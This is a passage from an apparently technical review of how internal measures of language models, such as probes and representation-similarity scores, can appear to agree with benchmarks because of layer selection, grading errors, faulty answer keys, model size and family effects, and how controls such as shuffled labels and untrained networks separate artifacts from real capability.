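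Park and colleagues also report a correlation, across eight benchmarks, between how often the knowledge probe disagreed with the model and how far apart the two probes' directions were. The rank correlation was 0.976 for Llama 3.1 8B and a non-significant 0.619 for Qwen. They interpret this as a geometric explanation of why models fail to use their knowledge. But if a model gets most items right, both probes are trained on the same activations with nearly the same labels, which will tend to give them similar directions and similar answers. The overlap between the labels could therefore produce much of the correlation.

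### Choosing the layer that matches best

A researcher can also create agreement without training anything, by computing many internal quantities and reporting the one that matches the benchmark best. Layers are the usual candidates. If a layer carries no information about the label, its AUROC on a test with m positive and n negative items varies around 0.5 with a standard error of

√((m + n + 1) / (12mn))

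With 100 items in each class, the standard error of an uninformative layer's AUROC is 0.041. The highest of 40 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.16 standard deviations above the mean. The best of 40 uninformative layers would therefore have an AUROC of about 0.5 + 2.16 × 0.041 = 0.59, and a report that gave only this figure would make the layer look weakly informative.

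Real layers aren't independent, because each one adds to the vector it receives from the layer below. If the chance errors of any two layers correlated at 0.8, the best layer's expected score would be only 0.54. Searching through single numbers within an activation is riskier because there are far more of them. The best of 4,096 independent, uninformative numbers would score about 0.65. Larger samples help a great deal. With 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative items, the best of 40 independent layers would score only 0.51.

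To avoid this inflation, researchers choose the layer on one set of items and report its score on another. *LUMOS*, Park and colleagues, and the trivia experiment all did this. If there are too few items to split, researchers can repeatedly shuffle the labels, rerun the whole search, and record the best layer's score. The score with the real labels should be clearly higher than those scores.

Testing on new items removes only the inflation that comes from chance. Suppose one layer reflects the capability and predicts the model's right and wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.70, while another reflects only the topic and reaches 0.77, as in the earlier example about science and history questions. Choosing the layer that best matches the answers picks the topic layer, which will also match best on new items from the same benchmark. Choosing a layer this way therefore favours whichever one best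 carries a shared artifact, if the artifact predicts the scores better than the capability does.

### The argument about circular analysis in neuroscience

Neuroscientists argued about this kind of selection in 2009, after Kriegeskorte and colleagues warned against "double dipping", which means using the same data to choose what to analyse and to test it. The remedy, as with layers, is to make the choice on an independent dataset. *Phase-Amplitude Coupling and Phase Synchronization*, a later study of memory, describes choosing brain regions this way.

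*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* uses an imaginary study to explain the problem. A treatment has no overall effect on a group of neurons, but when the researchers split the neurons by their activity before the treatment, they find that the quiet ones became more active and the active ones became quieter. Random variation would produce this too, because some neurons were quiet only by chance in the first measurement. Similarly, retesting a model only on benchmark items it failed once would make it appear to improve.

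*Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition* (Vul, Harris and colleagues, 2009) started the main dispute. fMRI is a brain scan that measures activity in tens or hundreds of thousands of small cubes called voxels. Some studies had reported very high correlations between this activity and personality or emotion, including one of 0.88 in 13 people. Vul and colleagues estimated that personality scales rarely have a reliability above 0.8 and fMRI measures rarely above 0.7. If the errors are independent, even a perfect relationship between a trait and brain activity should then produce a measured correlation of no more than about 0.74. Many of the 274 correlations they collected from 55 articles were higher.

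A survey of brain-imaging researchers collected accounts of how they had computed correlations between brain activity and behavioural measures in 53 articles. In 28 of these, the researchers had chosen voxels because their activity correlated with the behavioural measure, then reported the correlation in those same voxels. Reporting the internal quantity that best tracks a benchmark is the same procedure, with layers in place of voxels and models in place of people.

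The critics disagreed more about what had gone wrong than about whether selection inflates correlations. *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo* (2009) argues that searching the whole brain for correlations is a valid, single-step way to find regions related to a trait, and that the survey mistook a description of how researchers plot their data for a description of a second test. Critics also estimated the inflation at only about 0.12. Yarkoni (2009), in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, agreed that the correlations were grossly inflated but mainly blamed small samples combined with strict significance thresholds. In a small sample, only a very large correlation can pass a strict threshold, so the correlations that pass tend to be overestimates. *Discussion of "Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies"* (2009) describes the problem as ordinary selection bias, neither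 new nor specific to brain scans.

Both sides have a point, because finding an effect and estimating its size are different tasks. A search through all the layers, properly corrected for their number, can show that at least one carries information about the label. But the best-scoring layer's score is still too high on average if it comes from the same items as the search. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* adds that researchers may spread the selection over months of preliminary plots and tests, until they lose track of which came first. Someone who tries several layers, prompts and types of probe before settling on one could easily do the same.

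Yarkoni's point about small samples matters most for comparisons between models, because researchers usually have only a few models to compare. With eight models and 40 internal quantities unrelated to the benchmark, the highest correlation with the benchmark would typically be about 0.74 by chance. With 100 models, it would be closer to 0.2.

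## Can errors in grading make an internal measure look accurate?

Testing a probe on new items doesn't help if the grades on those items are wrong. A benchmark score counts the answers that a grader accepted, so it only estimates how many were right. The grader may be a person, a program that compares words, or another language model. When researchers use grades to evaluate an internal measure, they are comparing two estimates, and errors the two share make the internal measure look more accurate than it is.

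Graders that compare words can fail a correct answer because it contains extra words. ROUGE-L, a common grader of this kind, finds the longest sequence of words that an answer shares with a reference answer, in the same order but not necessarily side by side. The score is usually the harmonic mean of two shares, the fraction of the answer's words that match and the fraction of the reference's words that match, so it is low if either is low. If the reference is "Paris", the answer "Paris" scores 1, but "The capital of France is Paris" scores only 0.29, because five of its six words don't match. Researchers often require a score of at least 0.3 or 0.5, so this correct answer would fail.

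Length can affect a measure of the model's confidence too. The probability a model assigns to a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. At 0.9 per token, a 5-token answer has a probability of 0.59 and a 20-token answer has a probability of 0.12. A long correct answer can therefore get a low confidence score, and the grader can also mark it wrong.

### When do grading errors favour a measure?

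Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, worked out what a grader's errors do to the AUROC of an uncertainty score, a number that should be higher for answers that are more likely to be wrong. Let A be the score's true AUROC, p the share of accepted answers that are really right, and n the share of rejected answers that are really wrong. Suppose the grader's errors are unrelated to the score, both among right answers and among wrong ones. Their result then simplifies to

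measured AUROC = 0.5 + (A − 0.5)(p + n − 1)

With p and n both at 0.9, a true AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.74 and a true AUROC of 0.70 becomes 0.66. Every AUROC moves towards 0.5 by the same proportion, so their ranking stays the same on average, as long as p + n is above 1. Santilli and colleagues call the measured AUROC "unbiased" in this case, which is true of the ranking but not of the values.

If grading errors are related to the score, the measured AUROC can be too high or too low. It is too high when the grader tends to accept answers that the score marks as confident, whether or not they are right.

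For example, suppose a model gives 1,000 answers. Half are correct, half are long, and length is unrelated to correctness. The grader marks 40% of the long, correct answers as wrong and makes no other mistakes.

| | Long | Short |
|---|---|---|
| Right, accepted | 150 | 250 |
| Right, rejected | 100 | 0 |
| Wrong, rejected | 250 | 250 |

A score based only on length, with shorter answers rated more likely to be right, has a true AUROC of 0.50. But 250 of the 400 accepted answers are short (62.5%), and 350 of the 600 rejected answers are long (58.3%). Counting ties as half, the measured AUROC is the average of these two shares, or 0.60. A probe that detected correctness, with a true AUROC of 0.625 and no connection to length, would also get 0.60 because the grader's errors would lower its AUROC slightly, so nobody could tell the two apart from their measured AUROCs.

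Testing on a new dataset wouldn't expose the problem if the same grader marked the answers, because the length score would do about as well there. Grading errors are therefore harder to detect than cues that exist in only one dataset.

A bias shared by the score and the grader can leave the AUROC unchanged, so Santilli and colleagues' claim that any such bias distorts it is slightly too strong. If the grader in the example also accepted 40% of the long wrong answers, the accepted and rejected answers would each consist of 250 long and 250 short ones. The length score's AUROC would return to 0.50, even though all the grader's errors fell on long answers.

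### How much does answer length matter in practice?

Santilli and colleagues tested 8 uncertainty methods with 7 graders, on 4 sets of questions and 4 models of about 7 billion parameters. Some methods score a single answer, for example by its total probability or by its perplexity, which averages over the tokens so that length matters less. Others, such as semantic entropy, sample several answers and measure how much their meanings vary. Both kinds use the probabilities the model assigns to its output. Only the probes use activations. They are logistic regressions trained to predict grades from the activation at the last token of the answer.

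Changing the grader changed the ranking of the methods, with the probes, perplexity and whole-answer probability shifting most relative to one another. The researchers also included answer length alone as a baseline. It was competitive with the real methods under graders based on word overlap or on embeddings (numerical summaries of meaning), but ranked last when another language model judged the answers.

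Four people checked each of 450 answers to help determine which graders to trust. The model judges agreed with them best, followed by a version of ROUGE-L that measures only how much of the reference appears in the answer, so extra words don't lower the score. However, all 450 answers came from Qwen2.5-7B, and one of the judges was Qwen2.5-72B, a larger model from the same family, so the check is weaker evidence of how well that judge grades answers from other model families.

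*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) gives clearer evidence about internal measures because it includes three that were not trained on grades. Eigenscore measures how varied the activations are across several sampled answers, eRank measures how many dimensions the activations effectively use, and LogDet summarises how activations vary within a single answer. The table shows AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over three sets of questions, with ROUGE-L and with GPT-4o-mini as the grader.

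| Method | What it reads | AUROC, ROUGE-L | AUROC, model judge | Correlation with length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eRank | Activations | 0.765 | 0.638 | 0.76 |
| Eigenscore | Activations | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.83 |
| Semantic entropy | Outputs | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.44 |
| Perplexity | Outputs | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.84 |
| Length-normalised entropy | Outputs | 0.547 | 0.617 | 0.31 |
| LogDet | Activations | 0.545 | 0.520 | −0.19 |

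eRank and Eigenscore were the best methods under ROUGE-L but fell behind semantic entropy and perplexity under the model judge. They can't have learned the grader's mistakes from training labels, so they probably respond to something that also affects ROUGE-L. Length may explain part of this, but not all of it, because perplexity correlated with length just as strongly and its score didn't fall under the judge. In Mistral 7B, all six methods scored lower under the judge.

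In this study, length still helped predict which answers the judge marked wrong, with AUROCs from 0.64 to 0.73. That doesn't necessarily contradict Santilli and colleagues, since the lowest-ranked method can still beat chance. Wrong answers tended to be longer, so length may have been a real sign of error. The judge might also have been biased against long answers, and only human labels could distinguish between these explanations.

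### Do model judges solve the problem?

Santilli and colleagues recommend using model judges where possible, after checking them against human grades on each new task. Their main caveat is that the problem returns if the same model is both the judge and part of the uncertainty method. Suppose one model groups sampled answers by meaning to compute semantic entropy, and also compares the final answer with the reference. If it treats two similar names as the same person, it will group answers containing either name together, which lowers the measured uncertainty, and it will also accept the wrong name as correct. Santilli and colleagues expect such errors to be fairly rare.

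A probe trained on a judge's labels can learn the judge's errors. Santilli and colleagues trained some of their probes on labels from Qwen2.5-72B, which was also one of the graders. Like any probe trained on benchmark grades, these probes can score higher by repeating the judge's mistakes.

*Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) suggests averaging the results over several judges, which reduces the influence of any one model, prompt or model family. Averaging can't remove errors that all the judges make, and these can be common. The panel of nine judges described earlier was worth only about two independent votes.

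Few researchers check their automated graders against human judgements. Ilia and Aziz (2026), in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, reviewed 67 papers on uncertainty in language generation. Of these, 61 used an automated grader to decide which answers were right, and only 14 of the 61 (23%) compared it with human judgements.

Ilia and Aziz also had people grade answers from four models and compared the results with those of automated graders. On TriviaQA with Qwen 2.5 7B, the best of seven uncertainty methods had an AUROC of 0.82 under human grades, and the worst, the entropy of the model's answers, had 0.67. With the least accurate graders, the AUROC of the first method fell to an average of 0.71 and that of entropy rose to 0.96. With the most accurate graders, the two fell to 0.74 and 0.62, so entropy still ranked below the other method.

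They conclude that grading errors hurt the most informative methods most. Errors unrelated to a method's score would produce some of this pattern, because they pull every AUROC towards 0.5 and so lower high ones more. With only 100 answers per comparison, the method that looked best under human grades was probably also lucky. But neither explanation accounts for a rise from 0.67 to 0.96. They also found that graders of similar accuracy could rank the methods quite differently, so overall accuracy isn't enough to show that a grader is safe to use. None of the seven methods reads activations, so these results are only indirect evidence about probes.

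In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) had small language models write conclusions from logical premises. They graded the conclusions by keyword overlap and with two model judges, then tested probes with both kinds of grade. The keyword grader accepted 15.7% of the answers, but the judges, applying a strict standard, accepted only 5.5%. With the keyword grades, probes reached an AUROC of 0.856 in a transfer test, and ten visible features of the answer, such as its length and completeness, reached 0.870.

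Villuri and colleagues argue that keyword grades "manufacture" probe signal and that transfer tests don't reveal it. The mechanism is plausible, since a keyword grader makes the same kinds of mistake on new problems, but their figures are weak evidence that it explains the probes' success. With the judges' labels, the visible features did even better on the 4-billion-parameter model (0.947 or 0.970, depending on how strict the judges were), and the probes still reached 0.818 or 0.837. In this experiment, an answer's appearance mostly did indicate whether it was right, because the models usually failed by writing fragments.

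They then removed the need for a grader by giving models premises and a conclusion and asking whether the conclusion followed. The researchers knew the right answers from how they had built the problems, and the model had to reply with one word. Qwen3-0.6B answered "yes" to all 1,200 problems, although half of the conclusions were invalid. Yet a probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964 on types of logical argument it hadn't been trained on. Grading errors can't explain this result. The plausibility of the conclusions explains part of it, since a probe still reached 0.817 when the model saw the conclusion without the premises.

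### What if the answer key is wrong?

Even a perfect judge will make mistakes if the reference answer is wrong. Santilli and colleagues told the four people who checked their 450 answers to ignore their own knowledge and decide only whether each answer meant the same as the reference. If the reference was false, all four should have rejected a true answer. Their check therefore measures how well the graders apply the answer key, but can't detect errors in the key.

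Wrong answer keys can be common even in a benchmark written by specialists. FrontierMath consists of original, very difficult mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After a further human review, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) announced corrections to 135 problems and the removal of 12 more, together 42% of the original 350. Some of these errors may not have been wrong final answers, since a problem can also be ambiguous or badly posed.

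*FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, backlist's summary of Epoch's posts, reports that the corrections raised models' scores but left their rankings broadly similar. This suggests that the errors had lowered most models' scores by about the same amount. The errors could still distort comparisons within one model, because a probe's agreement with the grades depends on which items have wrong answer keys.

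Wrong answer keys that cluster in one subject can make a probe that detects only the topic look more accurate than it is, as ParaRel's incomplete keys can. Suppose the earlier example used topology instead of length, 40% of the topology keys were wrong, and none of the model's wrong answers happened to match a wrong key. The probe would then have a measured AUROC of 0.60 for predicting success, although its true AUROC would be 0.50.

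Errors in the answer key can also make wrong answers count as correct. If a problem has a tempting shortcut that leads to the wrong result, both its writer and the model may take it. The grader then accepts the model's answer, and a probe that detects the model's confidence appears to have correctly predicted a success.

An answer key can also be correct but written in a form that the grader fails to match. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) describes stored labels that marked "true" as wrong when the reference was "yes", and marked answers to true-or-false questions as wrong when the reference was a letter. For a 4-billion-parameter model, 47% of the answers labelled incorrect came from problems whose reference was a letter or a yes-or-no answer. Some of those answers were presumably wrong, but a probe could score higher against these labels by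 recognising the type of question. In one pooled evaluation, two kinds of probe did worse than a rule based on length in all 20 runs.

### Does the probe agree with the key or with the truth?

Items with known errors in the answer key are useful for testing whether a probe tracks the true answer or the answer in the key. On most items the two are the same, so the probe could be tracking either, as on the ally trials in the game that Jayabahu designed.

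For a probe that scores possible answers, researchers would keep the items with wrong keys out of training and compare the probe's scores for the key's answer and the true answer. They should use items on which the model gave a third answer, because otherwise a probe that only tracked the model's answer could appear to detect the truth or to have learned the key. A probe with no information would score the true answer higher about half the time. With 12 items, a probe would have to do so on at least 10 to differ clearly from chance.

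For a probe that predicts success, researchers would instead check whether it scores the right answers that the grader rejected like the accepted answers or like the wrong ones. In the length example, the length score gives all 100 rejected right answers the same value as the long wrong answers. A probe that detected correctness would tend to score those 100 like the other right answers.

How much the test shows depends on the kind of error in the key. A probe trained mostly on correct keys can't predict scattered typing mistakes, so agreeing with the truth on those items shows only that it didn't learn random noise. The test is more informative when the errors follow a pattern, for example because they reflect a common misconception or because one careless person wrote the items on a subject. How an audit finds errors also matters. An audit that relies on AI models will tend to find items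 where the models' answers differ from the key. It could miss items where the models and the key have the same wrong answer, which are the most likely to expose a shared error.

No one seems to have published this test with a probe on a benchmark's own errors. Epoch's corrections to FrontierMath would supply suitable items, but most of the problems are private, so few outsiders could use them.

*Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) is the closest work, and it concerns wrong labels in training data. Its method starts from a classifier that has learned to reproduce its training labels, including the wrong ones. For each example, the method finds the parameters that would change most if the classifier were trained on that example, then checks whether this pattern is more typical of the labelled class or of another one. When the label is wrong, the pattern tends to fit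 the true class better. In nine text settings with three language models, this method detected wrong labels better than the other methods that use only the final model. A network can therefore reproduce a wrong label while its internal quantities still indicate the right one. But the method uses gradients in classifiers, so the results don't show how errors in a benchmark's answer key would affect a probe.

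Arithmetic would suit the test because the correct answers are known. Sun and colleagues have shown that probes can recover the first digit of the correct sum when the model writes a different one. Researchers could introduce a grading error by marking every correct answer that begins with 7 as wrong, then train a probe on those grades. Since a probe can read the first digit from the activations, it would probably learn to predict failure for those sums. It would then agree with the faulty grades more closely than a probe that detected only real correctness.

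## Why might an internal measure rise with benchmark scores across models?

Larger language models usually score higher on benchmarks. They also have more layers and wider ones (more numbers in each activation). Any internal quantity that depends on width or depth will therefore tend to track benchmark scores across models, whatever it is supposed to measure. Even width, which developers choose before training, would probably correlate with scores in a typical set of models.

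A common check is the partial correlation, which estimates how strongly two quantities would correlate among models of the same size. If x is the internal quantity, y the benchmark score and s the logarithm of the number of parameters, then

r(x, y with s fixed) = (r_xy − r_xs × r_ys) / √((1 − r_xs²)(1 − r_ys²))

Suppose an internal measure and benchmark scores correlate at 0.8 across models, and each correlates at 0.9 with log model size. Their partial correlation controlling for log size is (0.80 − 0.81)/0.19 = −0.05, so size can account for all of the correlation.

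The partial correlation is sensitive to small changes in the inputs. If the original correlation were 0.85 instead of 0.80, the partial correlation would be 0.21. Studies of a few models can't measure correlations that precisely. With eight independent models, an observed correlation of 0.8 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.22 to 0.96.

The number of parameters is also an incomplete measure of scale, because models differ in how much text they were trained on. Suppose two measures each correlate at 0.9 with overall scale and have nothing else in common, so they correlate with each other at 0.81. If the number of parameters correlates at only 0.8 with overall scale, holding it fixed still leaves a correlation of 0.61 between the two measures.

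### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) made a prominent claim of agreement across models. They gave 1,024 images from Wikipedia to vision models and the matching captions to language models. For each image, they found the ten nearest images in the vision model's activations and the ten captions nearest to its caption in the language model's activations. The alignment score is the average share of neighbours the two lists have in common.

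Language models that were better at predicting text had internal representations more similar to those of vision models. The language models with more similar representations also did better on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and GSM8K, a test of grade-school maths. Huh and colleagues, who reported these results, propose that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

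Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that width and depth can both inflate similarity scores. The width effect is easiest to see in centred kernel alignment (CKA), a common measure of global similarity. CKA compares two models' tables of how similar each item is to every other item. In a space with many dimensions, random vectors are nearly at right angles to each other, so each item is similar to itself and to almost nothing else. The two tables then look alike even if the models have nothing in common.

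If two models' activations are random and independent, with d dimensions each, their CKA over n items is about d/(n + d). With 1,024 items, that is 0.11 for 128 dimensions, 0.50 for 1,024 and 0.80 for 4,096. Real activations vary mostly along fewer directions, which lowers these figures, but the chance level still depends on the model. The nearest-neighbour score has a chance level of 10/1,023, or about 1%, for any number of dimensions.

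The depth effect arises because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. This inflates the score, as choosing the best layer within one model does, and deeper models offer more pairs to choose from. But the inflation grows slowly with depth. A 24-layer vision model forms 576 pairs with a 24-layer language model and 1,920 with an 80-layer one. If chance errors were independent, the best match would average 3.1 standard deviations above the mean with 576 pairs and 3.4 with 1,920. Depth alone therefore probably matters less than width.

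### Calibration against a permuted null

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by measuring how much similarity remains when the images and captions no longer correspond:

1. Compute the similarity for every pair of layers and keep the highest.
2. Shuffle the captions so that they no longer match the images, using the same shuffle for every layer, and again keep the highest similarity.
3. Repeat the shuffle, for example 200 times, and sort the results together with the real score. With 201 values, the 191st is the threshold.
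4. If the real score is above the threshold, divide the excess by the largest excess possible. Otherwise the calibrated score is zero.

Shuffling the data preserves each model's width, depth and activations, so the shuffled scores show how high the score gets without any real correspondence. For example, a small model might score 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50, and a large one 0.80 with a threshold of 0.75. Both have a calibrated score of 0.20 (0.10/0.50 and 0.05/0.25), so the large model's apparent advantage disappears.

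They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The table shows how strongly each kind of similarity correlated with the language models' performance ranking.

| Similarity measure | What it compares | Raw | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Global geometry | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes | Global geometry, after the best rotation | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | Which items are close together | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |
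| CKNNA | Similarities between shared neighbours | about 0.87 | about 0.87 |

The global measures lost much of their correlation with performance, while the local ones kept theirs. A version of CKA that emphasizes short distances showed no alignment after calibration, so the models seem to agree on which items are neighbours but not on how far apart they are. Gröger and colleagues call this weaker claim the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

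The correlation is still 0.85 after calibration, so chance similarity can't explain why better language models align more closely with vision models. But calibration doesn't control for size, and the better models are mostly the larger ones. The correlation therefore doesn't show that we can learn anything about capability from alignment that we couldn't learn from size.

### Does the local trend hold up?

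Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Back into Plato's Cave* that the local similarity is coarse, because ten neighbours out of 1,024 are the nearest 1% of items and may share only a broad category. When they searched a million image–caption pairs instead, the trend disappeared for the ten nearest neighbours but returned for the nearest 1%. Collection size can't be the whole explanation, because two models of the same kind, such as two language models, still agreed well in much larger collections.

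They also tested whether the 2024 trend continued in newer language models. On MMLU (a test of general knowledge), ARC, GSM8K and a logic benchmark, the old trend line predicted the newer models' alignment worse than guessing their average. The trend partly continued on HellaSwag and text prediction.

The captions may explain some of this failure. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, compared 21 language models and found that alignment correlated with MMLU scores at 0.46 on the Wikipedia captions and 0.66 on detailed captions written by people. On the detailed captions, alignment also correlated with ARC at 0.73, and calibration left both figures unchanged. The correlation with GSM8K was not significant. They conclude that alignment is not a universal proxy for capability and may mainly reflect world knowledge.

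These correlations also don't control for model size. If alignment and MMLU scores each correlated at 0.81 with log model size and were otherwise unrelated, they would correlate with each other at 0.66, which is the correlation Herbst and colleagues report.

### Rank and entropy as measures of capability

Researchers have also proposed measures that need only one model, and some have cited a correlation with model size as evidence for them. *Diff-eRank* (2024) compares the effective rank of activations (how many dimensions they use) before and after training. In the OPT family, this difference rose with model size, as did performance at predicting text. But effective rank can't exceed the width of the activations, so the difference can also be larger in wider models.

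*Large Language Model Evaluation via Matrix Nuclear-Norm* (2024) reports a related quantity, matrix entropy, for ten sizes of the Pythia family. On a set of instructions, it fell with each increase in model size, from 0.77 in the smallest model to 0.49 in the largest. This is consistent with matrix entropy measuring either capability or size, and the data can't distinguish the two because there is only one model of each size.

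Chakraborty and colleagues divide their two measures of spread by the model's width (its number of available dimensions) to make models comparable, but this doesn't necessarily solve the problem. If two models both spread their activations over the equivalent of 100 dimensions, but one has 1,000 dimensions and the other 4,000, their normalised scores are 0.10 and 0.025. The wider model looks more compact although both use the same number of dimensions. This could contribute to the negative correlations with benchmark scores, although the two measures correlated only moderately with log model size across the eight models (−0.51 and −0.41).

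Their entropy floor, by contrast, comes from the model's next-token probabilities and doesn't depend directly on the width of the activations. Its strong correlation with size probably arises because larger models predict text better. Chakraborty and colleagues controlled for size in one comparison, which shrank the entropy floor's rank correlation with TruthfulQA accuracy from −0.80 to −0.29. With eight models, the 95% interval around −0.29 runs from roughly −0.86 to 0.59, so the result is compatible with no relationship or a strong one.

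Some internal quantities may not depend on width. *Readout Representation* (2025) measures how far an activation can move before the input can no longer be recovered from it. This distance grew with width in vision models but did not vary systematically with width in language models.

A better design varies the training as well as the size. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) describes 108 models with 4 to 75 million parameters, trained on different amounts of text and with different settings, such as the learning rate. Researchers can therefore compare models that have the same dimensions but perform differently. The unembedding matrix turns the final activation into a score for each possible next token, and the paper calls this matrix's effective rank "predictive but not deterministic" of performance. These models are tiny by current standards,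 so the relationship could differ in larger ones.

### Models of one family are not independent data points

Most comparisons include several models from the same developer, and these usually share an architecture and much of their training data. If five models from one family all score about 70% on a benchmark with an internal reading of about 0.6, and five from another all score about 50% with a reading of about 0.4, the correlation across the ten models is close to 1. But this is effectively a comparison of two families, and any difference between their training data could explain the correlation.

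Internal and behavioural measures both cluster by model family. *What Makes Two Language Models Think Alike?* (2024) compared the activations of 43 models from ten families and found that family and release date explained most of the differences. *Hidden Clones* (2026) tested 17 models that answer questions about images. Their patterns of right and wrong answers correlated at 0.67 within families and 0.53 across them. By the paper's estimate, the 17 models were equivalent to fewer than three independent ones.

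Five of the eight models in Chakraborty and colleagues' study are from the Qwen family, so their results may not be independent. The study's one significant benchmark correlation had a p-value of 0.03, which would rise to about 0.14 if the eight models counted as only five independent ones.

Statistical models can account for families. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a study of multilingual benchmarks, gives each family its own baseline accuracy and its own relationship between accuracy and size. It warns that treating related observations as independent makes confidence intervals too narrow.

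Linguists have the same problem because human languages inherit features from common ancestors. *Computational Typology* (2025) separates correlations across language families from those within them. For two grammatical features, the correlation across families is clear, but the interval for the correlation within families runs from −0.67 to 0.98. With only a handful of AI model families, there would probably be at least as much uncertainty.

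Comparing models within one family removes many differences in training, but almost everything else about the models then tends to depend on their size. Models from different families can be similar in size and differ in ability, but comparing them brings back the differences in training.

### Holding size fixed can remove the capability too

Size may be a cause of capability and not just a nuisance variable. Huh and colleagues suggest that larger models align better because they can represent a wider range of functions, and so are more likely to find the best one. If they are right, holding size fixed removes much of the convergence they want to explain.

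Suppose size completely determines capability, and that an internal measure and a benchmark are both good measures of capability, each correlating with it at 0.9 with independent errors. The two measures then correlate with each other at 0.81 and with size at 0.9, so their partial correlation controlling for size is zero. The same three correlations could appear if the internal measure responded only to width and had nothing to do with capability. A partial correlation near zero therefore shows that the internal measure adds nothing to size as a predictor of the score, but it doesn't show that the measure is invalid.

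Controlling for model size is more informative when models of the same size differ in capability. If capability correlated with size at 0.9 and each measure correlated with capability at 0.95, the partial correlation between the two measures, controlling for size, would be 0.64. Calibrating against shuffled data is less likely than controlling for size to remove the effect of real capability, because it subtracts only the similarity that remains when the items are mismatched.

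## Which controls separate a shared artifact from a shared capability?

A control is an extra measurement that should come out differently depending on whether a particular artifact explains the agreement. Each control tests only some of the rival explanations, so a probe can pass several controls and still agree with a benchmark because of an artifact they didn't test. Some controls cross formats with categories, while others test whether the probe learned the task itself instead of reading the answer from the model, or whether the model had seen the test items before.

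### Random labels

A flexible probe might use the activations only to recognise the input and learn the rest of the task by itself, in which case its accuracy is weak evidence about the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a test for this, called a control task, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018, to identify the part of speech of each word in a sentence, using 45 tags such as "plural noun".

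The control task assigns a random tag to every word in the vocabulary. If "dog" gets the adverb tag, every "dog" in the text counts as an adverb. These tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can predict them in new sentences only by identifying each word and applying the tag it memorised in training. Selectivity is the accuracy on real tags minus the accuracy on random ones.

| Probe | Activations | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
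|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear | ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Linear | Untrained layers | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | ELMo, layer 1 | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probes were about equally accurate on the real tags, but the large neural network probe also learned nearly all of the random ones. Its 97.3% accuracy on the real tags could therefore come largely from memorising words. Cutting it to 10 hidden units raised selectivity with almost no loss of accuracy.

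Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that the ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table, which returns the tag it saw for each word in training and guesses the most common tag for new words. Choosing probes for high selectivity therefore favours probes that are bad at memorising, although memorising words is part of knowing a language. Hewitt and Liang had also noticed that their neural network often mistook singular names ending in -s for plurals, and suspected that it was combining clues in ways the linear probe couldn't. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the more flexible probes are more accurate overall, so restricting them leads to more misinterpretation.

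Accuracy on random labels also depends on the activations. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), it dropped substantially when the probes were applied to a model with random weights. In the 2019 results, it ranged from 65.2% to 75.7% for the same linear probe. Selectivity therefore doesn't separate the probe's contribution from the model's. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations, and reports that this number is more stable than accuracy across ten probe settings.

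Researchers still use control tasks. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) applies one to part-of-speech tags, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) takes high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property.

That conclusion is too strong for a probe trained on benchmark grades. If we shuffle the grades among the items, any probe should have an AUROC of 0.5 on held-out items. The topic-only probe from the earlier science and history example had an AUROC of 0.77, so it would beat this baseline by 0.27 without detecting anything about individual answers. Shuffling reveals leaks between training and test items, but not cues, such as topic, that predict the real grades.

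A closer equivalent of the 2019 design would assign one random label to each topic. If the probe can learn those labels, the activations identify the topic clearly enough that topic could explain the probe's success on the real grades, though the probe might still be using something else.

### Untrained networks

An untrained network has no capabilities. If a probe on its activations predicts a trained model's benchmark grades as well as a probe on the trained model's own activations does, the second probe's agreement with the benchmark is not evidence of a capability.

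Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's vectors for single words but used untrained layers to combine them. The linear probe still identified 96.3% of the parts of speech, only 0.3 points less than on ELMo's trained second layer. Random layers scramble the word vectors but keep words distinguishable, and most words usually have the same part of speech. Training would seem to have added almost nothing to the second layer if accuracy were the only measure.

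The probe learned 75.7% of the random tags from the untrained layers and 65.2% from ELMo's second layer, so it probably relied less on word identity in the trained model. Using random tags and an untrained model together is more informative than using either control alone. The amount of probe training data also matters. Zhang and Bowman (2018) found that trained networks clearly beat untrained ones when the probe had fewer training examples.

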